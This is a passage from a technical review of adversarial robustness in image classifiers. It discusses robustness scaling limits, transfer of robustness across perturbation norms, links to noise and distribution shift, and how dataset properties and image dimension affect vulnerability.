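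They began by asking how far larger networks and more data could raise robust accuracy. They adversarially trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on up to 100 million synthetic images, then fitted the loss under attack with a formula of the form

$$L(N, D) = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}} + E,$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The constant $E$ is the loss that remains however large both become. From it, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that robust accuracy levels off near 90 percent, even with unlimited synthetic images of perfect quality. They put the cost of reaching human performance at about $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations. Their best network took more than $10^{21}$.

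That network scored 93.68 percent on unaltered images and 73.71 percent under AutoAttack, a standard combination of four attacks. To estimate human accuracy, three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of the 2,629 images that the network got wrong. If people would label the other 7,371 correctly, their average accuracy would be 90.46 percent, close to the predicted ceiling.

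Bartoldson and colleagues used labels from the language model GPT-4 to help them find invalid images, which no longer recognisably showed the labelled object. They judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid. In 39 percent of these, the network and most of the people gave the same wrong answer. The benchmark counts these answers as the network's errors, although the network changed its answer just as people did. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's score to 79.49 percent.

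The close match between the human score and the predicted ceiling is partly luck. The three raters also misread some of the unattacked originals, because images that fool a robust network tend to be hard. This accounts for 3 or 4 of the 9.5 points of human error, according to a rough calculation from the published figures. The sample was also small and unusual, since all three raters were members of the team.

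We also can't tell from the study how common invariance-based examples are at 8/255. If an attack changes an image's true label but the network's prediction stays the same, the benchmark counts the prediction as correct. Any such image would be among the 7,371 that the raters didn't see.

In April 2026, 73.71 percent was still the highest confirmed score at this budget on RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The network that Mądry and colleagues introduced in 2017 has a score of 44.04 percent there. MeanSparse, a modified version of the record network, scored 75.28 percent at first, but a stronger attack reduced this to 73.10 percent. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, counted 98 robust models in this category of the leaderboard, none published after 2024.

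In June 2026, Stalder, Grewe and colleagues reported in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters* a score of 74.32 percent for an adversarially trained network that adds random noise to each image and then smooths it. The score fell to 73.00 percent under a version of AutoAttack suited to randomised defences. Stalder and colleagues suspect that their method is robust partly because the filter hides useful gradients from the attacker.

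### Two failures or one mismatch

The altered 3 that people read as an 8 and the network still calls a 3 is an invariance-based example if we start from the original 3. If we start from an ordinary 8, the same image is a sensitivity-based example, because people still read the altered 8 correctly and the network doesn't. Jacobsen and colleagues make this point themselves. Without a budget limiting the size of the change, both terms describe the inputs on which the network and people disagree. With a budget, the image may be only an invariance-based example, because the nearest ordinary 8 may differ from it by more than the budget allows.

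This favours a single mismatch between how the model and people judge similarity, which is also Salvatore and colleagues' explanation. As well as the classifiers discussed earlier, they tested CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text. Natural images typically score about 0.3 against a simple, fitting description. Starting from noise, Salvatore and colleagues found images that scored at least 0.6, and these varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible directions. The number of directions was about the same for "a photo of a bedroom" as for a string of random letters. The starting noise inflates this number, as it did for the classifiers, but CLIP does score these images higher against the text than it scores real photographs.

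Jacobsen (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, argues instead that the term "adversarial example" covers a series of model limitations, some perhaps still undiscovered. Separate failures may need separate fixes. Rauter and colleagues tested this by training small MNIST networks on both kinds of example. They asked ten people to relabel 500 invariance-based examples because the labels from Tramèr and colleagues' algorithm proved unreliable. An ordinary network retrained on the algorithm's labels classified only 7.9 percent of unaltered digits correctly.

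| Training | Unaltered digits | Sensitivity-based examples | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Adversarial, then invariance-based | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both at once | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Training on one kind and then the other undid much of the earlier gain. Training on both at once gave a better balance, but the network was still less robust to sensitivity-based examples than the adversarially trained one and less robust to invariance-based examples than the ordinary one. Each test used only 100 examples, so the four-point difference between the last two rows of the final column could be due to chance.

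Both failures can fairly be described as a single mismatch between the model's answers and people's, but that is close to true by definition, since a model that agreed with people on every input would have neither. This doesn't mean one fix would work for both. Adversarial training penalises any change of answer within a set distance of a training example, so where the true label changes within that distance, it trains the network to give the wrong answer.

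## Whether robustness to one kind of perturbation carries over to others

If a single fault caused all adversarial examples, making a network robust to one kind of perturbation should also protect it against the others. Researchers can test this directly by adversarially training a network against small L-infinity changes, then attacking it with changes measured in another norm, or with rotations, fog or new colours.

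### How the budgets differ in shape

Besides L-infinity and L2, this work uses the L1 norm, which adds up the sizes of all the changes. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) attacked CIFAR-10 networks with an L-infinity budget of 4/255 (0.0157) and an L1 budget of 2000/255 (7.84). Networks trained against these attacks reached 71.0 and 66.2 percent robust accuracy respectively, so the two are about equally hard to resist. But they allow very different changes to the 3,072 numbers in an image. The table adds an L2 budget of 0.35, the geometric mean of the other two.

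| Budget | Largest change to a single number | Change to each number if spread evenly |
|---|---|---|
| L-infinity, 0.0157 | 0.0157 | 0.0157 |
| L2, 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.0063 |
| L1, 7.84 | 1 (the full range), for seven numbers at once | 0.0026 |

Changing every number in the input by the full L-infinity budget produces a change with an L1 size of 48, six times the L1 budget. Raising a single number from 0 to 1 is well within the L1 budget but is 64 times the L-infinity budget. A network can therefore resist every change allowed by one budget and still fail on most of those allowed by the other.

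In a linear classifier, an L-infinity attacker can shift the output by up to the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and an L1 attacker by up to the budget times the largest of those values. For weights of a given Euclidean length, spreading them over more inputs therefore makes the classifier more robust to L1 attacks but less robust to L-infinity attacks.

L2 is an intermediate case. The largest L2 ball that fits inside either the L1 or the L-infinity ball has a radius of 0.14. But a linear classifier that resists both L1 and L-infinity attacks also resists every mixture of them, and the mixtures cover an L2 ball of radius 0.35. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) describes an earlier method that trains networks against only L1 and L-infinity attacks to make them robust to attacks in the other L-norms.

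### A task in which the two kinds of robustness conflict

Tramèr and Boneh prove that robustness to one norm can rule out robustness to another. In their task, the label $y$ is 1 or −1, and each input has one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

- The strong feature $x_0$ equals $y$ with a fixed probability, say 95 percent.
- Each weak feature is $y\eta$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1, where $\eta = \alpha/\sqrt{d}$ for some constant $\alpha$.

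With $d = 3{,}072$ and $\alpha = 2$, $\eta$ is about 0.036. A single weak feature is then barely better than a coin toss, but the sign of their sum gives the right label 97.7 percent of the time. Suppose the attacker has either an L-infinity budget of $2\eta$, about 0.072, or an L1 budget of 2. No classifier can then have an average error below 50 percent over the two attacks, for the following reason:

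1. Take an input with the label 1. The L-infinity attacker lowers every weak feature by $2\eta$, so that their average falls from $\eta$ to $-\eta$. The strong feature hardly matters to this attacker and stays as it was.
2. Take an input with the label −1. The L1 attacker spends the whole budget on reversing the strong feature. The weak features still average $-\eta$.
3. The attacked inputs from the two classes now have exactly the same distribution, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other.

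The strong feature is robust under L-infinity and non-robust under L1, and the weak features are the reverse. Ilyas and colleagues explain adversarial vulnerability by networks' reliance on useful but fragile features. If they are right, training against one norm should push networks toward features that may be fragile under another, as these are. So if robustness failed to carry over, that would count against a single remedy, but not necessarily against a single mechanism.

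Tramèr and Boneh prove a similar result for L-infinity changes and small rotations or shifts. They arrange the features in a grid, and the spatial attacker hides the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones. A shift of up to three pixels in each direction gives 49 possible positions. A classifier can be robust to all of these shifts, but only by relying on the weak features, which the L-infinity attacker can reverse.

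### From one norm to another in trained networks

The conflict is much milder on CIFAR-10. A network that Tramèr and Boneh trained against L-infinity attacks alone withstood both L-infinity and L1 attacks on only 16.4 percent of test images. One trained against L1 attacks alone withstood both on 53.1 percent, so robustness carried over much better from L1 to L-infinity than the other way. A network trained on whichever attack was stronger for each image withstood both on 61.1 percent. Without any conflict, the best possible figure would have been 66.2 percent, so the conflict lowered the result by only about five points.

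Robustness to rotations carried over less well. A network trained on rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 3 pixels had no robustness to L-infinity attacks. Training on both kinds of attack raised accuracy to 65.7 percent when the attacker could use either one, but accuracy fell to 56.0 percent when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with a smaller L-infinity change.

One result suggests that robustness to different perturbations is partly shared. The network trained against both norms classified 61.1 percent of images correctly under both attacks, and its accuracy averaged over the two attacks was only slightly higher, at 64.1 percent. So for most images it withstood both attacks or neither. Tramèr and Boneh suggest that some images are easier to classify robustly, whatever the perturbation.

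On MNIST, a network trained against L-infinity changes of 0.3 became robust to that norm only. It had learned to ignore pixel values below about 0.3. Because most pixels in a handwritten digit are 0, this blocks most L-infinity attacks, but an L1 or L2 attacker can push a few pixels past the threshold. The network withstood all three attacks on only 6.8 percent of digits. Training had protected it against one kind of attack without removing the weakness that the others exploit.

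Later results follow the same pattern. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from the RobustBench leaderboard and found that their robust accuracy was 12.3 percentage points lower when averaged over several norms than under L-infinity alone, and 23.5 points lower under the worst norm. Networks trained against L-infinity were consistently weakest against L1 attacks. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) combines several networks and chooses among them for each image. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, it classified 73.58 percent of unaltered images correctly but withstood all three of the L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks on only 39.65 percent. On CIFAR-100, it withstood all three on 18.23 percent, compared with about 15 to 16 percent for two earlier methods.

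### Attacks that a network never trained against

Perturbations bounded by a norm are only a small part of what an attacker can do. In *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran 32 attacks of five types against networks trained on 100 ImageNet classes. One type, the elastic attack, bends the image as if it were printed on rubber. Training against large elastic changes made networks more robust to those changes but less robust to the other four types, so increasing robustness to one kind of perturbation can reduce robustness to others.

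They also found that a single budget can give the wrong impression. If an attack is weak, almost any trained network seems to resist it. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, therefore used six budgets for each attack $A$ and scored a network by

$$\mathrm{UAR}(A) = 100 \times \frac{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_k)}{\sum_{k=1}^{6} \mathrm{ATA}(A, \varepsilon_k)}.$$

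The score is the network's accuracy summed over all budgets, as a percentage of the same sum for the best accuracy achieved at each budget by training against that attack. A score of 100 therefore means that the network does as well as networks trained specifically against the attack. The score was averaged over six attacks that were not used in the network's training: L1 changes, elastic changes, changes to the frequencies that JPEG compression stores, and artificial fog, snow and striped noise, each optimised to cause errors.

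| L-infinity training budget (out of 255) | Score against L-infinity | Average score against the six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 1 | 46.4 | 30.7 |
| 4 | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 8 | 82.6 | 42.2 |
| 16 | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Robustness carries over when the training perturbations are small. Training against tiny L-infinity changes more than doubles the score against attacks as different as snow and stretching. When the maximum change allowed in training exceeds about 8, the network keeps improving against the attack it trained on but gets worse against the others. This suggests that training against small changes partly repairs a weakness shared across attacks, while training against larger ones makes the network specialise.

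L2 training carried over better, with an average score of up to 50.7, and it helped substantially against every unforeseen attack except fog. Adding L-infinity attacks to the training raised the average only to 50.9, far below the scores above 80 that models reached against the attacks they were trained on. Training without attacks can also reduce some of the shared weakness. AugMix, which mixes randomly altered copies of each training image, raised an ordinary ResNet-50's score from 13.2 to 23.2 without lowering its accuracy on clean images.

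*Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compared 21 attacks, including "semantic" ones that alter visible properties of an image, such as its colours. Training against norm-bounded attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks, but training against most semantic attacks tended to reduce robustness to norm-bounded ones. Summed over all pairs of attacks, the effect was slightly negative. However, the experiments started from a network already robust to L-infinity changes, so some of the harm may come from further training undoing what the network had learned.

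### Adversarial examples as a form of distribution shift

Vulnerabilities to different perturbations could share a cause even though no single defense fixes them all. The broadest argument for a common cause treats adversarial examples as failures under distribution shift, where inputs differ systematically from the training data. On this view, a model that relies on superficial patterns fails when something disturbs them, such as fog or an attacker who picks the worst shift available. Non-robust features are then one kind of superficial pattern, and adversarial training changes which superficial patterns a network relies on without ending that reliance.

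Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) quantified part of this case in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*. They added Gaussian noise to images by drawing an independent random number for each pixel value from a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. They then asked how close the nearest error must be if the network misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the noisy copies of an image.

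For a linear classifier, the answer is exact. The boundary is a flat surface at some distance $d$ from the image, and only the part of the noise that points straight at the surface can carry a copy across it. This part is a single random number with standard deviation $\sigma$, however many dimensions the image has. It exceeds $d$ with probability $\Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$. Setting this equal to $\mu$ gives

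$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu).$$

Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier misclassifies 1 percent of the copies of an image with Gaussian noise at $\sigma = 0.1$. If the decision boundary is flat, the nearest error is at an L2 distance of about 0.23, because $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is about −2.33. The typical length of the noise is $0.1 \times \sqrt{3072}$, or about 5.54, so the nearest error is about 24 times closer than a typical noisy copy. Szegedy and colleagues' finding that a small computed change does far more damage than large random noise is therefore much less surprising, since the same flat boundary can produce both effects.

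The formula also shows why noise errors must become extremely rare before a network is robust. For the nearest error to be 0.5 away instead of 0.23, the classifier could misclassify only about one noisy copy in 3.5 million. A network that Ford and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 images with noise at $\sigma = 0.15$ still misclassified 22.5 percent of test images with the same noise.

If a classifier's decision boundary is flat, the distance from an image to the nearest misclassified point can be calculated from the error rate on copies of that image with Gaussian noise added. Neural networks don't have flat boundaries, but when Ford and colleagues measured both quantities for several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks, most images fell close to the line that the formula predicts. Adversarial training made networks better at classifying noisy images, and training on noise gave them some robustness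 to adversarial attacks.

### Where the link to noise breaks

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends part of the result to classifiers with boundaries of any shape. If a classifier misclassifies a share $\mu$ of noisy copies, at least half of the copies lie within $-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$ of an error. This doesn't guarantee an error near the clean image. For example, a classifier could be right everywhere within 5.7 of the clean image and wrong everywhere beyond. At $\sigma = 0.1$, it would misclassify about 1 percent of noisy copies, yet the clean image would have no adversarial example nearby. For clean images, the link between errors in noise and nearby adversarial examples has been observed but not proved, and it depends on boundaries being nearly flat.

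The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is an exception. It withstands L-infinity changes of 0.3, but Ford and colleagues found that it was less accurate than an ordinary network in Gaussian noise (78.2 percent versus 96.9 percent) and when random pixels were set to extreme values (27.5 percent versus 81.4 percent). The network thresholds pixel values, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

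Adversarial training improves accuracy under some other kinds of shift and reduces it under others. On CIFAR-10 images with the most severe artificial fog, it reduced accuracy from 76.6 to 44.2 percent, and on images with the lowest contrast, from 85.7 to 55.3 percent. On images blurred as if through frosted glass, it raised accuracy from 51.1 to 80.2 percent. Conversely, Serban and colleagues note that the usual remedies for one common type of distribution shift don't help with adversarial examples. If all these failures are one phenomenon, it is in the sense that networks rely on patterns that can change, but that description is too general to predict which remedy will help with which change.

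Attacks with realistic edits fit the distribution-shift view better than attacks with faint noise do. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) used a language model to propose changes to a photograph's background, weather or surface colours, and an image generator to make them. The search kept edits that brought the classifier closer to an error, and the language model rejected results that looked implausible or altered the main object. With at most 100 queries per image, the method fooled all eight ImageNet classifiers more often than four earlier attacks did.

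Edits that worked on one photograph often worked on others of the same class, and sometimes on other architectures. This suggests that the edits disturbed patterns the networks had learned about the class, rather than a quirk in how they handled a single image. Two of the eight networks had undergone adversarial training, but they are a weak test of whether its protection carries over, because Ford and colleagues report that publicly released ImageNet networks trained this way were barely more robust to PGD attacks than ordinary networks.

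### Examples on and off the data manifold

Realistic images form a thin sheet that researchers call the data manifold. An attacker can leave the sheet by adding faint noise, or stay on it by making changes such as rotating a letter slightly or changing the thickness of its strokes.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, separated the two cases by making a dataset whose manifold they knew exactly. A program drew the letters A to J in 1,000 fonts and shifted, sheared, scaled and rotated them. An ordinary attack changed the pixels by up to 0.3 in L-infinity. An on-manifold attack changed the program's settings instead, so it always produced an image that the program could have drawn.

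Stutz and colleagues searched for the image on the manifold closest to each ordinary adversarial example, and it was almost always the original letter. The attacks had therefore left the manifold at nearly a right angle, as they would if the boundary were tilted in the way Tanay and Griffin described. They found a similar result for handwritten characters, although there they could only approximate the manifold from neighbouring images.

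On-manifold adversarial examples became rarer as the training set grew, in step with the test error. This is close to true by definition, because an on-manifold example is an image that the data could have contained and that the network gets wrong, and test error counts the same mistakes. The attacker only searches for such images instead of sampling them at random. More training data covers more of the manifold, so fewer of these images remain. More data barely changed the success rates of ordinary attacks unless the network was adversarially trained.

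Training with on-manifold adversarial examples made networks more accurate on test images, especially when data were scarce. By contrast, networks trained with ordinary adversarial examples needed about 1.5 to 2 times as much data to reach the same accuracy.

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, compared on-manifold and pixel attacks on a network trained with nearly unlimited data. The network classified whether a drawn curve crosses itself. It trained on 66 million images, using each only once, and reached 98.75 percent accuracy. The most effective on-manifold attack lowered accuracy only to 94.8 percent, while a barely visible pixel change, with an L2 size of 0.15, lowered it to 12.86 percent. A program computed every label from the curve itself, so neither wrong labels nor repeated exposure to the same images can explain these errors.

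The two percentages are not directly comparable, because an attacker who controls only the shape of a curve has far fewer directions to search than one who controls 3,600 pixels. But the errors also differ in which images they affect. The network's ordinary errors were mostly on hard images, and 53 percent of them were within the smallest measured distance of a curve with the opposite true label, compared with 6 percent of all images. Errors under the pixel attack were spread over easy and hard images alike.

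Kindermans and Staats then added Gaussian noise to the training images, which thickens the sheet so that small pixel changes no longer move an image off it. Adversarial errors fell by about 90 percent, and most of the remaining errors were on hard images. Ford and colleagues' formula may explain why this worked so much better than noise training on photographs. With noise at $\sigma = 0.08$, a flat boundary 0.15 away corresponds to a 3 percent error rate on noisy images, which a network can reach on simple line drawings.

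## How the training dataset changes vulnerability

Ordinary networks classify MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs almost equally well, but adversarial training works far better on the digits. Mądry and colleagues' MNIST network got 89.3 percent of digits right under L-infinity changes of 0.3, while their CIFAR-10 network got fewer than half of the photographs right under changes about a tenth as large. Ding, Lui and colleagues asked in *On the Sensitivity of Adversarial Robustness to Input Data Distributions* (2019) whether the images themselves, rather than the difficulty of the task, could produce such a gap.

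### Changing the images but not the task

Most pixels in MNIST's digits are black or white, while the pixel values in CIFAR-10's photographs are spread over the whole range. Ding and colleagues therefore made each dataset's pixel values more like the other's, then trained and tested new networks on each altered dataset.

For the photographs they used saturation, which replaces each value $x$ between 0 and 1 with

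$$\hat{x} = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{sign}(2x-1)\,|2x-1|^{2/p}.$$

Level $p = 2$ leaves the image unchanged. Higher levels push every pixel value toward 0 or 1, and lower levels pull it toward the middle. A photograph at level 16 looks harsh, but people can still tell what it shows.

| Saturation level | Ordinary training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: clean accuracy | Adversarial training: robust accuracy (8/255) |
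|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93.8% | 77.5% | 33.0% |
| 2 (original) | 95.0% | 85.4% | 43.2% |
| 4 | 93.8% | 80.4% | 64.0% |
| 8 | 93.3% | 80.4% | 78.1% |
| 16 | 92.9% | 79.9% | 79.4% |
| Infinite | 80.3% | 80.0% | 79.7% |

Between the original images and level 16, clean accuracy under ordinary training falls by about two points, while robust accuracy under adversarial training nearly doubles. Beyond level 64, clean accuracy drops sharply, probably because the images have lost information.

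Smoothing gave the strokes of the MNIST digits soft grey edges by averaging each pixel with its neighbours and keeping the larger of the old and new values. Clean accuracy stayed between 98.5 and 99.3 percent on every version of MNIST, but robust accuracy at a budget of 0.3 was 98.1 percent on pure black-and-white digits, 95.1 percent on the originals and 83.1 percent on the smoothest ones. Even brightening or darkening CIFAR-10 images, as a different camera setting might, changed robust accuracy considerably with little effect on clean accuracy.

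Ding and colleagues explain why transforming the data can change robust accuracy without changing clean accuracy. A classifier can undo a reversible transformation before classifying, so the best possible clean accuracy stays the same. But the attacker perturbs the data after the transformation, with an unchanged budget.

Their example uses inputs of $d$ random numbers between 0 and 1. Suppose the label depends on whether the first number exceeds 0.5. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of $\varepsilon$ can flip the answer only if that number is within $\varepsilon$ of 0.5, which is true of a share $2\varepsilon$ of inputs. Now rearrange the inputs so that the label depends on whether the average of all $d$ numbers exceeds 0.5. A perfect classifier still exists, but the average of many random numbers is nearly always close to 0.5, and shifting every number by $\varepsilon$ shifts the average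 by $\varepsilon$. The vulnerable share is now at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{4d\varepsilon^2}.$$

With 3,072 numbers and a budget of 8/255, it rises from 6.3 percent to at least 91.7 percent.

### Why black-and-white pixels help

Saturation leaves the attacker less room, because a pixel at 0 or 1 can move in only one direction. Ding and colleagues tested whether this explains saturation's effect on robustness by letting the attack push pixel values outside the valid range. Robust accuracy on fully saturated photographs fell only from 79.7 to 79.4 percent, so they rejected the explanation.

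Saturation also moves the classes further apart, and datasets with larger distances between classes tended to allow more robustness. But distance doesn't fully explain the differences in robustness either. When the contrast of black-and-white MNIST was lowered until its classes were as close together as those of a smoothed version, robust accuracy was 98.5 percent on the low-contrast version and 89.6 percent on the smoothed one.

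They did not pursue the question further, but rounding would explain much of the pattern. If every pixel is 0 or 1, a network can round it to the nearer value and erase any L-infinity change below 0.5. This also works on the low-contrast digits, whose values are 0.105 and 0.895, because a change of 0.3 doesn't move either value past 0.5. Rounding doesn't work on soft grey edges. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues learned a similar threshold.

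At intermediate levels, saturation amplifies faint contrasts. For example, saturation at level 4 turns neighbouring pixel values of 0.49 and 0.51 into 0.43 and 0.57. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 (about 0.03) can reverse the original contrast but not the amplified one.

Rounding erases a small perturbation whether it works because of a predictive pattern, a quirk of one model or overlapping features. The experiments therefore show that robustness depends heavily on the data, but they can't show which of these causes made perturbations work on the original images.

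A dataset can be harder for ordinary networks to classify but easier for adversarially trained networks to classify under attack. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothes in the same format as the MNIST digits. Ordinary networks scored 92.7 percent on it and 88.3 percent on a version that keeps only the outlines. Under attack, adversarially trained networks scored 65.3 percent on the full pictures and 86.6 percent on the outlines.

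### How far apart the classes are

If an attacker's allowed perturbation could turn a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog, no classifier could be both accurate and robust. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes were this close in four datasets by finding each training image's nearest neighbour from another class. The table gives the smallest L-infinity distance they found in each dataset, excluding a few duplicates and very noisy images.

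| Dataset | Attack budget | Smallest distance between classes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.737 | 7.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 | 6.8 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.094 | 3.0 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 | 36 |

Yang and colleagues summarise the ratios as 3 to 7, which fits the first three datasets. Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet's classes, has a far higher ratio because its budget is so small. MNIST's ratio falls to about 2.5 at the more common budget of 0.3.

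A robust classifier exists whenever the distance between classes is more than twice the size of the attacker's perturbation. Yang and colleagues prove this with a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class. If an attacker moves a CIFAR-10 image by 0.031, the image is at most 0.031 from its own class and at least 0.181 from any other, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

This rules out overlapping classes as the reason networks fail on these datasets, but it doesn't show that a network could learn to succeed. The classifier in the proof has to know every image in each class, and comparing a new photograph pixel by pixel with the training images is a poor substitute for that knowledge.

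Separation is also a weak condition. Two images count as far apart in L-infinity if just one of their 3,072 values differs enough. A dataset with random labels would also be separated if it had no near-duplicates. Images outside a dataset can also fall in the gaps between the images in it. MNIST's classes are 0.737 apart, yet Tramèr and colleagues changed what people saw in about a fifth of digits with edits of 0.3.

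Yang and colleagues blame the training methods. The methods that produced the most robust models also left large gaps between training and test accuracy. Dropout, which switches off random units during training, narrowed the gap for two of these methods. This fits Schmidt and colleagues' view that robust learning needs more data than ordinary learning.

### Photographs and medical scans

Separation varies between kinds of image. In *The Effect of Intrinsic Dataset Properties on Generalization*, Konz and Mazurowski (2024) compared four sets of natural images with seven sets of radiology images, such as chest X-rays and brain scans. They turned each set into a two-class task and measured two of its properties.

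The intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions in which the images really vary. They estimated it from the distances between neighbouring images. It has little to do with the number of pixels: resizing the images from 32 to 512 pixels a side barely changed it. Label sharpness measures how alike two images can be and still have different labels:

$$\hat{K} = \max_{j,k} \frac{|y_j - y_k|}{\|x_j - x_k\|_2}.$$

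With labels of 0 and 1, this measure is one divided by the smallest Euclidean distance between two images with different labels. It was about 2.5 times higher for the radiology images, which makes sense because a small tumour can change the label of a scan that otherwise looks healthy.

Konz and Mazurowski trained six networks on 500 to 1,750 images from each of several natural-image and radiology datasets, then measured how much a one-step attack raised the loss. The networks trained on radiology images were usually more vulnerable. Intrinsic dimension probably doesn't explain the difference, because the two kinds of dataset overlap in it. CIFAR-10 and the chest X-rays, for example, both have an intrinsic dimension of about 15 to 17. Konz and Mazurowski use intrinsic dimension to predict errors on ordinary test images, and they attribute the difference in vulnerability to label sharpness.

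Across all eleven datasets, sharper labels correlated with more damage. At a budget of 1/255, the correlation was between 0.47 and 0.77, depending on the network. But the paper's appendix shows that among the natural images alone, the correlation was negative for all six networks at every budget, from −0.24 to −0.66. Among the radiology images, it was mostly positive, ranging from −0.23 to 0.71.

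Much of the overall correlation therefore comes from the difference between the two groups, and anything else that distinguishes X-rays from photographs could produce it. Four natural datasets are too few to show that sharp labels make networks more robust, but they don't support the opposite claim either.

The theory behind label sharpness has a gap too. Konz and Mazurowski argue that with enough data, a network's output changes about as steeply as the labels do, which limits how much a small perturbation can change the output. They prove this only for changes from one real image to another. Stutz and colleagues found that ordinary attacks leave the data manifold almost at a right angle, so the proof doesn't cover them.

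### More pixels without more content

Researchers often blame the number of pixels itself. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, proved a theorem of this kind for images. Take a class to which the classifier assigns no more than half of all possible images. Let $U$ be the class's greatest density, with $U = 1$ if its images are spread evenly over all possible ones. In the form corrected by Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, the theorem states that at least a share

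$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}$$

of the class is either misclassified already or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of $\varepsilon$. If $U = 1$, a distance of 1 is enough for 99.3 percent of inputs. Two random images the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph are typically about 22.6 apart, and this distance grows with the number of pixels, so the change looks ever smaller by comparison.

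But a class with $U = 1$ would consist of pure noise. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged MNIST images by replacing each pixel with a $b \times b$ block of identical pixels, to change the number of pixels without changing the content. Ordinary networks became much more vulnerable as the images grew.

However, they prove that enlarging the images does not make the best possible classifier more vulnerable. If a classifier can withstand a change of L2 size $\varepsilon$ on the small images, another can withstand $b\varepsilon$ on images enlarged $b$ times in width and height. The second classifier can average each $b \times b$ block of pixels and pass the result to the first, because averaging shrinks the L2 size of any perturbation by at least a factor of $b$. The enlarged images also have $b$ times the L2 norm, so the perturbation that can be withstood stays the same relative to the image. Adversarially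 trained networks behaved as the theorem predicts, and each doubling of the width and height doubled the perturbation needed to fool them.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared MNIST enlarged to 56 by 56 pixels (3,136 dimensions) with CIFAR-10 (3,072 dimensions). The CIFAR-10 networks were far more vulnerable, with or without adversarial training. So high dimension doesn't force a classifier to be vulnerable, although ordinary training can produce a more vulnerable classifier when the dimension is higher. Shafahi and colleagues attributed the differences between datasets mainly to the complexity of the images.

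Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider enlarged MNIST too simple to settle the question. They instead shrank large images to between 64 and 400 pixels a side, using photographs of seeds, photographs of food, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to match to one of ten image generators. They trained 192 networks in all.

They also estimated the volume that each class occupies, to check whether the theorem gives a useful guarantee for real images. Seed photographs of 32 by 32 pixels filled very little of the space, and larger images filled an even smaller share. A calculation from their figures for the 32 by 32 photographs shows that the theorem guarantees nothing until the attacker can change a typical pixel value by about 0.5, which is enough to turn any picture grey. The estimate is rough, because computing it required many altered copies of each photograph.

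Larger images were easier to attack. Fooling the most robust network on 90 percent of the food photographs took a typical change of 0.018 per pixel value at 64 pixels a side, but only 0.0075 at 400. For the AI-generated pictures, the typical change fell from 0.0084 to 0.0018. If enlarging the images had only repeated pixels, fooling a network close to the best possible would have taken the same change per pixel value at every size.

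These results don't isolate dimension as well as enlarged MNIST does, because a large photograph contains fine detail that a shrunken copy lacks. A network can learn to rely on that detail, which an attacker can then change. The effect was strongest for the AI-generated pictures, where the generators may differ only in faint traces.

One of the four architectures, built on CLIP, resized every image to 224 by 224 pixels before classifying it. Its vulnerability still rose with the size of the original image, even though the network's input size was fixed. The extra pixels mattered here because they gave the attacker finer control or the image more detail. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry or the networks' architecture mainly explains the trend.

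### Evidence from other kinds of data

The clearest experiments on the role of data, by Ding and colleagues and by Shafahi and colleagues, use only MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST. MNIST is a poor guide to other datasets because thresholding its pixels defeats many L-infinity attacks. Reliance on a few datasets also limits several results from earlier sections. The direct measurements of edits that change what people see come mostly from MNIST, and the experiments on memorized label noise use MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the similar CIFAR-100. The separation between classes is better established because Yang and colleagues also found it in larger photographs.

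There is little evidence on data other than images. Tabular data, such as bank records, mix numbers with categories and must obey rules, so a small L2 change may produce a record that couldn't exist. *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025), a review, finds little theory of robustness for such data and no widely accepted way to test robustness.

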